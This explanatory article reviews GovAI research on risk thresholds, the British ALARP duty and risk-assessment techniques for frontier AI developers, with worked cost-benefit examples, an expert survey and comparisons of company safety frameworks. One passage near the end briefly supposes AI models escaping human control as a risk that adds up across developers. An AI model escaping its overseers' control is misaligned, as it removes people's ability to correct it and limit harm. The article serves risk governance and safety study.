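# GovAI researchers on risk thresholds and the ALARP duty for frontier AI developers

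## What ALARP means and why GovAI's 2023 review set it aside

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems. Their developers adopt safeguards against misuse and accidents, but these rarely remove a risk entirely, so someone has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Older hazardous industries have two common ways of deciding. One is a fixed limit on risk that no operator may exceed. The other is a duty to keep reducing risk until any further reduction would cost far too much for what it achieves. British regulators call this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", and often combine it with a fixed limit.

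Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, have written three papers on how far the methods of those industries carry over to frontier AI. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett wrote the first, a 2023 review of risk-assessment techniques. Markus Anderljung joined them for *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (June 2024). Marie Davidsen Buhl and Gaurav Sett wrote *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (October 2024) with all three. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. GovAI now lists Schuett as Jonas Freund, and the profile page under that name includes all three papers.

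### The British test

The usual legal reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The burden of proof therefore lies with whoever wants to leave the risk alone. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, points out that the case was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution. It came 25 years before the statute that now matters most.

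That statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, requires employers to reduce risks to employees and others "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the meaning of those words to *Edwards* in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites where major industrial accidents could happen. Risk specialists use the term ALARP where statutes use SFAIRP. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for its own staff, the two terms are interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

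Gross disproportion makes ALARP stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Let C be the cost of a safety measure and B the money value of the risk it removes. A measure passes an ordinary cost-benefit test when C is less than B. Under ALARP, the duty-holder must adopt it whenever C is less than d × B, where d is greater than 1. HSE gives no value for d in its introduction and warns that no simple formula exists, though it allows a greater disproportion where the initial risk is larger. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and removes risk worth £2 million. It fails the ordinary test, but an inspector applying ALARP might still require it. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

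Inspectors seldom need to do this arithmetic. They usually compare a firm's controls with "good practice", meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when applied appropriately to a relevant case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* lists the sources: Approved Codes of Practice, HSE guidance, technical standards, guidance from trade bodies, and even unwritten practice if an industry has defined it clearly enough. If a firm faces prosecution and did not follow the relevant part of an approved code, the court will find it at fault unless the firm can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A firm may also depart from other kinds of good practice, but it has to satisfy HSE that the resulting risk is no greater.

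Good practice can be less strict than the best that anyone does. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a stricter control merely because a few organisations have adopted it, and it lets a firm relax a standard it set for itself if the new standard still meets the ALARP test. ALARP also doesn't require a firm to add every conceivable barrier. Risks that are ALARP will still cause some harm, a consequence HSE calls uncomfortable but inescapable.

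For high hazards, where one event could harm many people, following good practice may not be enough. HSE expects the firm to ask what else would reduce the risk and to do whatever is reasonably practicable. When the consequences could be severe, HSE gives sound engineering and operating practice more weight than arguments that failure is improbable. A new technology may have no relevant good practice. Its operator follows whatever existing practice fits, then works from first principles, weighing the remaining risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it, with a formal cost-benefit analysis if the answer is unclear. Many frontier AI risks would probably be in this position, so a developer under an ALARP duty could not rely much on comparison with good practice, which settles most British cases.

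The gross disproportion test is under dispute. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judge in *Baker v Quantum* called it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that asks employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the Prime Minister had commissioned, took the same side. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended secondary legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 by the end of September, with clarifications of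 risk definitions more than 90 days late. HSE is also reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and had minor updates in 2003. Anyone applying ALARP to AI would therefore have to specify which version of the test they mean.

### What the 2023 review covered

In general risk management, residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures, and risk acceptance criteria are the conditions under which an organisation counts a risk as acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names ALARP as one established method for setting such criteria. Another is risk-bearing capacity, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Both methods come from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk-assessment techniques.

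In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) started from the same standard. They added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories to those in IEC 31010, and found more than 100 in all. They focused on catastrophic risk, which they loosely define as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. AGI companies are those that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs as well as or better than humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

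They then excluded techniques that deal only with business risks or neglect improbable disasters, techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, and many that engineers had developed to assess hardware. Among the rest, they favoured those that can handle complex interactions, combine different people's views and clarify future developments. They also preferred qualitative techniques, because the probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are hard to estimate. Where several techniques were very similar, they kept one to represent them.

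Koessler and Schuett sorted the ten remaining techniques by the three steps of risk assessment: identifying risks, analysing their causes, consequences and likelihood, and evaluating whether they are acceptable or need treatment.

| Step | Technique | What a company does | Authors' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for risks in them | Recommended |
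| Identification | Fishbone method | Works backwards from a risk to its causes | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draws how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collects expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
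| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event would change the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Maps safeguards before and after an unwanted event | Recommended |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Examines how a whole system of controls could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Answers set questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
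| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by consequence and by likelihood or vulnerability | Strongly recommended |

The GovAI researchers expected the list to look obvious to risk managers outside AI, and they say these techniques will not be enough for catastrophic AI risks. AI companies also need their own methods, such as tests for dangerous model capabilities. Bow tie analysis and the risk matrix are the two entries that matter most for residual risk.

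### Bow ties and matrices

A bow tie diagram has an unwanted event at its centre, causes on the left and consequences on the right. The analyst places preventive controls between the causes and the event to stop it from happening, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences to limit the damage. A fuller version adds the conditions that could make a control fail, and the maintenance, audits and training that keep controls working.

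Koessler and Schuett work through the case of users who get around rate limits, the caps on how much a customer can use a model through its programming interface. Users might open many accounts, steal other customers' access keys or run one key on several devices at once. The company can try to prevent this with authentication checks, limits tied to internet addresses and a cap on the number of devices per key. Users who still get around the limits might train another model on the many outputs they collect, which researchers had already done, presumably legally. The reactive controls are automated alerts for abnormal usage, human review of customer activity and suspension of offending accounts.

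A bow tie diagram includes the controls, so it shows the actual level of risk better than a list of dangers would, but it doesn't quantify that risk. It also assumes a straight line from cause to consequence and leaves out interactions, so it is poorly suited to something like competition between AI companies. It may be better for recording what staff already know than for finding anything new. A detailed diagram of a company's defences would also be useful to an attacker, so the company has to guard it.

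The company uses a risk matrix later, at the evaluation step. It rates each risk on two scales, usually of three to five points, one for consequence and one for likelihood over a stated period. The cell where the two ratings meet determines the risk's priority. The company can attach rules to the cells, for example that it must always treat risks with the highest consequence and likelihood. For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest adding "global" as the top category of consequence and giving consequence more weight than likelihood, so that a global risk of medium likelihood could outrank a major risk of the highest likelihood.

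Estimates of the likelihood of unprecedented catastrophes may be highly speculative. The authors suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability, the degree to which a weakness leaves a system open to harm, which can be rated on a scale as simple as high, medium and low. The rating rests mainly on whether preventive and reactive controls exist and work, which a bow tie analysis records. Together, the two techniques come fairly close to rating residual risk without estimating probability.

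The ratings still need careful handling. Comparing deaths with, say, lasting environmental damage requires a moral judgment, and people will disagree about it. If an analyst splits one risk into several narrower ones, each gets a lower rating, although the total danger has not changed. The categories only rank risks, so two risks in the lowest category do not add up to one in the category above.

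### What the review says about ALARP

ALARP appears in the paper only in an appendix table of five evaluation techniques that Koessler and Schuett left out. They list it together with SFAIRP and describe it as a way to set criteria that cover both the acceptability of a risk and the practicability of reducing it. They excluded it because it is "similar to risk matrices, which are more common". They give the same reason for excluding risk indices, which combine scored factors into one measure.

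GovAI's researchers excluded ALARP because they preferred to include only one technique of each kind, not because they found it unfit for AI. In the appendix, they object that some other techniques neglect rare disasters or work only for hardware, but they do not raise these objections against ALARP, and the paper makes no case for it either.

Both tools sort risks by how acceptable they are, but a matrix has no axis for cost. In the rate-limit example, if the company rates the risk as moderate and then caps the number of devices per key, the rating may fall by one category, or the scale may be too coarse to register the change. Either way, the matrix does not settle whether the company must also pay for human review, because its rules depend on which cell the risk falls in and do not account for the price or effect of the next safeguard.

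Under ALARP, the company has to adopt that next safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and may stop when no remaining option passes this test. This can reverse the order in which the company addresses risks. A low-ranked risk with a cheap and effective remedy would sit at the bottom of a matrix, perhaps for good, but ALARP would require the company to apply the remedy. By keeping the matrix as the representative, the review left out ALARP's rule for when a company may stop reducing risk.

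Restoring ALARP would also have been difficult because weighing a measure's cost against its benefit requires some estimate of how much risk it removes, and a vulnerability rating of "medium" is hard to compare with a sum of money. HSE accepts qualitative judgment in many cases but asks for a more detailed comparison when the case is unclear, which it says often happens with new technologies whose consequences could be serious.

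The review does not supply a fixed limit either. Koessler and Schuett assume that a company has already set its risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take) and its risk tolerance (how much it can bear). They treat how to set these limits as outside the paper's scope and a question for further research. They also note that the problem is circular, because a company should draw on its risk assessments to set the limits but needs the limits to judge the results of those assessments.

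## How two risk lines and a duty between them fit together

The 2023 review assumed that a company had already decided how much risk to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) address that decision in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. If a company uses a single threshold and estimates that its risk exceeds it, the company must add safety measures and estimate again before going ahead. Once below the threshold, it has no duty to reduce the risk further, even if a cheap precaution would remove much of what remains.

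Many industries use two thresholds instead. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold, the intolerable-risk line. The operator needs no further safety measures if the risk is below the lower threshold, the acceptable-risk line. Between the two lines, the operator must keep the risk ALARP. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 falls between the lines, so it may run only if its operator keeps that risk ALARP.

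*Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), which Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US Federal Railroad Administration, gives practical reasons for this arrangement. The upper line shows applicants which projects are not worth submitting, and the lower line spares low-risk activities needless requirements. Between the lines, the regulator can consider an activity's benefits and ask what else would make it safer.

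The details vary. HSE's version allows unacceptable risks in exceptional circumstances. Under the Sandia proposal for carrying natural gas by rail, an operator in the middle band would have to show that its risk is as close to the lower line as economically feasible, and the regulator could still refuse permission.

### Where costs and benefits come in

A regulator with only one threshold can allow for expensive safety measures by setting the threshold higher, which means accepting more risk. A regulator with two lines doesn't have to do this because, as Koessler and colleagues explain, the cost of safety measures affects how much an operator must do below the upper line but not where that line is set. An operator above the upper line must reduce the risk or stop, regardless of expense, while the gross disproportion test determines how cost counts below it.

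Guidance from other industries often says that benefits should not count above the intolerable-risk line. In a footnote, the GovAI researchers interpret this as a rule for applying the line. They argue that a regulator should always consider benefits when first setting the line, and that greater benefits can justify a less strict limit. A developer could not then excuse a breach by citing its model's medical value, because the regulator would already have considered such benefits.

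Koessler and colleagues present the two-line structure as common practice elsewhere and as one option for AI. They do not recommend an ALARP duty for AI developers. They note that ALARP may encourage companies to keep reducing risk, but that critics say it is vague, causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. Other requirements could apply between the two lines, such as using the best available technology, gathering more information or notifying a regulator.

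### How to define a line

Whoever sets a threshold must first decide which harms it covers. It might cover deaths, injuries or economic damage, and it might include all deaths or only those from a particular cause, such as biological attacks. A narrower category should have a stricter threshold because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. The US space industry used to apply a limit of 0.00003 to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 0.0001 for all three combined, roughly the sum of the old limits.

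Regulators often set separate limits for individual risk (the chance that a particular person dies) and societal risk (the chance that one event kills a group of people). To show why both are useful, the Federal Railroad Administration report gives the example of an oil pipeline that avoids cities. The pipeline's societal risk may be low, but it could still put the residents of one small community in serious danger.

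A threshold also needs a time period and a geographic area. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might fit the business cycle. But developing a biological weapon with a model's help might take several years, in which case the harm would fall outside the period. The US nuclear regulator considers the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. An AI threshold may have to cover the whole world, because developers offer their services globally.

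The rules must also specify what counts as causing harm. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have occurred without the model. That test alone would include a huge number of cases in which the model contributed only marginally, so a regulator might restrict the threshold to direct effects. Harm to users and attacks by people who misuse the model would then count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the GovAI researchers usually prefer to count only the increase.

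To set risk limits, some regulators have looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many use the same individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year. Few have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but Koessler and colleagues think AI may need one because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

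Such an analysis involves three difficult trade-offs. The first is between harms and benefits. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied that ratio to shipping. This would work less well for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. The second is how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, which the two-line structure handles by considering cost only in the middle band. The third is how to handle uncertainty, since a strict limit will sometimes block a system that is safe enough and a loose one will sometimes allow a system that isn't. The GovAI researchers favour a larger margin of safety where the harm would be more serious and harder to reverse.

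### What other industries accept

Limits on societal risk vary widely. The table compares three sets of rules by their limits on the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people. The British and Swiss figures come from Koessler and colleagues, and those for gas plants are derived from formulas in the Federal Railroad Administration report.

| Activity | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
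|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Liquefied natural gas plants, US fire-safety standard | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Fixed installations and road tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The GovAI researchers took the British and Swiss figures from the same Sandia report, but their figure for the lower British line is ten times what the report's formula gives. The formula sets that line at 10⁻⁴/N a year for accidents with N or more deaths, which is 1 in 10 million a year for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths.

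At 1,000 deaths, the upper Swiss line is 100,000 times stricter than the British one. Part of the difference arises because the Swiss limit applies to a single installation or 100 metres of road tunnel, while the British limit covers communities near roads, railways and ports. The gap also grows with the size of the accident, because the upper British line is 0.1/N and the Swiss one is 10⁻³/N², where N is the number of deaths. At 10 deaths, the Swiss line is 1,000 times stricter.

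The slope reflects how much worse a regulator considers one large accident than many small ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a rule from a guide by ANVS (2020), the Dutch nuclear safety authority, which allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100, so the limit is 10⁻⁵/10,000, or 1 in a billion. If the limit fell only in proportion to N, it would be 10⁻⁵/100, or 1 in 10 million. A proportional limit would allow the same average number of deaths per year from accidents of every size, while the Dutch rule allows a hundred times fewer from 1,000-death accidents than from 10-death accidents.

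These formulas are hard to extend to the catastrophes that concern AI researchers, so a regulator would find little to copy for harm on that scale. For 10 million deaths, the upper British line would be 1 in 100 million a year and the Swiss one 1 in 100 million billion, which no developer could hope to demonstrate. The Swiss authorities define their upper line only for accidents with up to 10,000 deaths. Hong Kong treats any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, so its limit for them is effectively zero, and the Sandia researchers point out that a frequency of exactly zero may be difficult to prove.

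### An ALARP calculation

The following example does not come from the GovAI papers. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would avert an average of 0.005 deaths a year (0.000005 × 1,000).

To compare this with the measure's cost, the company needs a money value for each death averted. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, including £1,694,000 for the human cost. With that figure rounded to £2 million, the benefit is £10,000 a year. If d, the disproportion factor in the ALARP test, is 10, the company would have to adopt the measure at any cost up to £100,000 a year.

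If the same accident killed 10 million people, the measure would avert an average of 50 deaths a year. Its benefit would rise to £100 million a year, and the company would have to spend up to £1 billion.

A low probability therefore doesn't excuse a company from expensive precautions if enough lives are at stake. In the smaller case, ALARP requires little. If the only available measure cost £200,000 a year, the company could leave the 1,000-death risk as it was. The required spending also depends directly on the probability estimate, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of an unprecedented event. If the initial chance of the 10-million-death accident were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the maximum the company would have to spend would fall from £1 billion to £10 million a year.

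With a constant disproportion factor, the calculation also differs from the Dutch rule by treating one accident that kills 10 million people as being as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill 1,000 each. An assessor could compensate by raising the factor for larger risks, as HSE allows, but would have to decide by how much. HSE derives its value of £2 million per death from ordinary workplace deaths, so at this scale the figure would not capture the collapse of institutions or the loss of future generations.

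The calculation is decisive only if the risk falls between the two lines. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is in the middle band under the British transport limits, but it is 10,000 times above the upper Swiss line. If regulators extended even the British line to 10 million deaths, the larger risk would be 1,000 times above it, and halving the risk would not be nearly enough. The company would have to find much stronger measures or stop, whatever the cost. For the worst catastrophes, where regulators set the upper line could matter far more than which disproportion factor they choose.

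### Who should set the lines

Koessler and colleagues say regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. A developer that set its own threshold would keep most of the profit from a looser one, while much of the harm from its frontier AI system would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

The GovAI researchers nevertheless encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds without waiting for regulators, partly because a company that sets a limit in advance will find it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Developers already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even if they never state it. The researchers also suggest that the public could take part through consultations, as it did when the US nuclear regulator set its safety goals.

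Schuett later surveyed other experts with colleagues at the OECD and the University of Oxford. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), they invited 379 people to take part in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the others were AI researchers from outside it. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), on topics such as how to define thresholds, who should set them and what companies should do after exceeding one. A separate public consultation with open-ended questions drew 45 participants.

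| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| There should be a line above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a line below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between these lines, companies should keep risk ALARP | 0.90 |
| There should be two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| There should be more than two tiers | 0.50 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
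| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Respondents supported each part of the two-line structure, including an ALARP duty that the survey defined by gross disproportion, but they were neutral on whether there should be two tiers of thresholds. Some may have wanted more than two, and several commented that the right number depends on the circumstances. Many were unsure, with about 24% neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the two-tier statement and 9% answering "I don't know". They agreed much more clearly, at 1.22, that different types of harm need different thresholds.

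The experts differed more from the 2024 paper on who should set the lines. Like the paper, they opposed letting companies decide alone, and their concern about conflicts of interest received one of the highest ratings in the survey, 1.54. But they preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people to governments acting alone. The two positions are compatible if a regulator makes the final decision after broad consultation, which the survey did not test directly.

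Agreement was weaker on how to choose the limits. Expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis were all rated about 0.6, while the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02. Respondents also agreed, at 0.82, that thresholds from other industries might not apply to AI. The survey offers some support for having two lines, but it does not help place them because Schuett and colleagues did not ask what probability of any particular harm would be acceptable.

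The results have other weaknesses. Only 114 to 120 of the 166 participants rated each statement about the number of thresholds. The survey also never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that they were. Some participants did question their suitability, including one who objected to risk thresholds in the consultation because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

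The experts agreed (mean rating 1.23) that a lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate. They still thought that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22) and that a company that exceeds one should examine its system further before releasing it (1.49). They were split (0.00) on whether unreliable estimates are a reason not to make a risk threshold a strict bar to deployment.

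## Why the authors let risk thresholds inform decisions but not settle them

In a 2024 paper that predates the survey, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set limits on what a model can do, and rely mainly on those limits when deciding whether to train or release it. They think that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform such decisions but not determine them.

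### Compute, capability and risk

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order in force when the paper appeared set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and a rougher one to its risks. Koessler and colleagues would use it to identify models that need closer scrutiny, but not to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

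A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company must add safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testers can check a model for such abilities, but their tests don't measure how many people want to misuse the model, whether those people can get access to it or how well society has prepared, all of which also affect the danger.

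A risk threshold covers all these factors because it limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. The GovAI researchers consider it the best basis for a decision in theory, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

### From a risk threshold to a decision

Other industries mostly use risk thresholds directly, estimating the risk and adding safety measures until the estimate falls below the threshold. Indirect use is less common, although the US nuclear regulator does this when it uses its safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements. An AI company that used a risk threshold indirectly would use it to set its capability thresholds.

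To do so, the company needs a risk model, which maps the ways a risk factor, such as an AI model's ability, could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues use the example of an AI model that can give instructions for acquiring biological weapons. The following numbers are invented to show how the steps connect.

The company first sets a risk threshold that allows the model to raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by no more than 1 in 10,000. It then maps how the model's instructions could lead to those deaths. A group has to want to carry out an attack, get useful help from the model, produce the weapon and release it. If the company estimates that ten groups will try each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. The company sets the capability threshold at the level of biological ability at which a model would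 give that much help.

Suppose a later model would raise each group's chance by 1 in 10,000. The yearly risk would rise by 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, so the company would need safeguards that deny the model's help to at least nine groups in ten. Staff could then check new models by testing their biological ability and the safeguards, without estimating the chance of an attack each time. But if 100 groups were trying instead of ten, the risk would still be ten times too high with the safeguards in place, and no test of the model would reveal the error.

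This is one reason Koessler and colleagues suggest combining the two routes. A direct estimate may show that a capability threshold was wrong from the start or has become outdated. They also criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asking how likely that harm is. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold stricter than necessary, for instance when malicious actors cannot access the model.

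### The case for and against

Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to make excuses afterwards, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Estimates of AI risk are uncertain and partly subjective, so a company could skew them towards the result it wants and still make them look plausible.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators either check the estimates, perhaps by requiring a safety case, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also have each assessor estimate a different part of the risk. For a biological attack, the parts would be how much the model helps with the idea, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The total would be harder to steer because no single assessor would control it, but shared optimism would still distort it. If the overall chance is the product of five estimates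 and each is half what it should be, the result is 32 times too low.

The authors take most seriously the objection that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. Past incidents provide little data, so assessors depend on modelling and expert judgment. The worst outcomes are improbable, and some may be of kinds that nobody has thought of. Researchers also have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. The authors propose better methods and more data on near misses and small-scale harm, but they accept that unreliable estimates are the main limitation of risk thresholds for now.

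Another objection is that AI models, like electricity, are general-purpose and have so many uses that their makers can neither foresee all the consequences nor take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem, since causing a harm does not always make someone liable for it. A regulator can likewise specify which effects count. The authors think the case for holding the developer to a threshold is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and there is no other company that built a product on the model and could answer for the harm.

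That reply deals with responsibility better than with foresight. Even a threshold that covers only biological attacks requires someone to work out how such attacks might happen. The authors expect early risk models to include only a few key scenarios, and estimates that leave out pathways tend to be too low.

Some advantages of risk thresholds do not depend on precise estimates. Measuring cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can help a company spread its safety spending consistently, though the authors concede that estimates without thresholds would do this too. A regulator that limits risk can also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, and avoids prescribing measures that soon become outdated. But it needs enough expertise to check each company's estimates.

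### A line that does not stop anyone

An intolerable-risk line is supposed to stop an activity however much it would cost to make it safer, and a threshold that only informs decisions cannot do that. Koessler and colleagues instead suggest softer consequences, such as requiring a company that exceeds a risk threshold to notify its board or a regulator, possibly one with a veto, or to run further tests. The company would consider its risk estimate together with its capability thresholds, its business risks and even whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

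The authors also allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax. It might do so because the capabilities bring substantial benefits, or because it has good reasons to think the estimates are unreliable.

The appeal to benefits is hard to reconcile with the authors' view that the intolerable-risk line should already account for those benefits. The appeal also comes after the company has seen the estimate, when the authors expect motivated reasoning.

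The unreliability of risk estimates is a better reason not to let thresholds settle decisions, because a strict rule based on a bad estimate would block some safe models and allow some dangerous ones. But the estimates can be too low as well as too high. A company could tighten a capability threshold on the basis of a doubtful estimate, but not accept doubt as a reason for a lax one. The authors do not propose this rule, although it would suit their preference for a larger margin of safety where harm is severe and irreversible.

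The researchers intend risk thresholds to influence decisions more as risk estimates improve. Until then, capability thresholds could serve as strict limits, because tests of what a model can do are less uncertain than risk estimates, but the paper says these too might only inform decisions. A developer following this advice might therefore have no limit as firm as the one for British nuclear plants.

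An ALARP duty only partly avoids the problem, because its cost test needs an estimate of how much risk a measure removes, but that estimate can often be much cruder. Under the earlier assumptions of £2 million per death, a disproportion factor of 10 and an accident that kills 10 million people, a company would have to adopt a measure costing £1 million a year if it cut the yearly chance of the accident by more than 1 in 200 million. Experts whose estimates of the reduction differed by a factor of 100 might still all put it above that figure. If the measure were a delay costing £10 billion, the figure would be 1 in 20,000, and the same disagreement could determine whether the company had to adopt it.

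Under ALARP, a company that cannot estimate a measure's benefit has trouble refusing it, because *Edwards* puts the burden of proof on the owner. The GovAI paper's approach instead allows a company to cite doubt about its estimates as a reason not to apply a threshold. ALARP therefore works better with weak estimates when precautions are cheap. It cannot replace the intolerable-risk line, because a company could adopt every measure that passes the cost test and still run a risk nobody should accept.

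### Risk compared with what?

An estimate also depends on its baseline. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the increase over the baseline, which they call marginal risk. They would express it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whose. If companies could also include the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

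GovAI returned to this problem in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief that two of the paper's three authors helped write. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI had to announce the change, ensure that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

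The reasoning is that refusing to help an attacker achieves little if another model will help instead. Williams and colleagues object that a company would first have to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Developers find this difficult even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

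Even with perfect information, the argument holds only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Accidents depend on the number of people exposed, so harmful medical advice from a second poorly protected chatbot adds to the harm from the first. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could roughly double the danger.

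Using competitors as the baseline also lets the least careful company set the standard. Each small increase in risk becomes part of the baseline for the next company, so the total risk can keep growing even though nobody accepts a large increase. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. ALARP also doesn't lower the standard for other firms when one fails to follow good practice. A limit on total risk would at least reveal the accumulation, though a regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among developers.

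### What developers commit to

Most companies have not stated how much risk they accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%.

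Only three companies stood out for defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Almost all the others scored below 10% on this.

| Company | Score for risk tolerance | Harm it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | A set of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| OpenAI | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
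| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |

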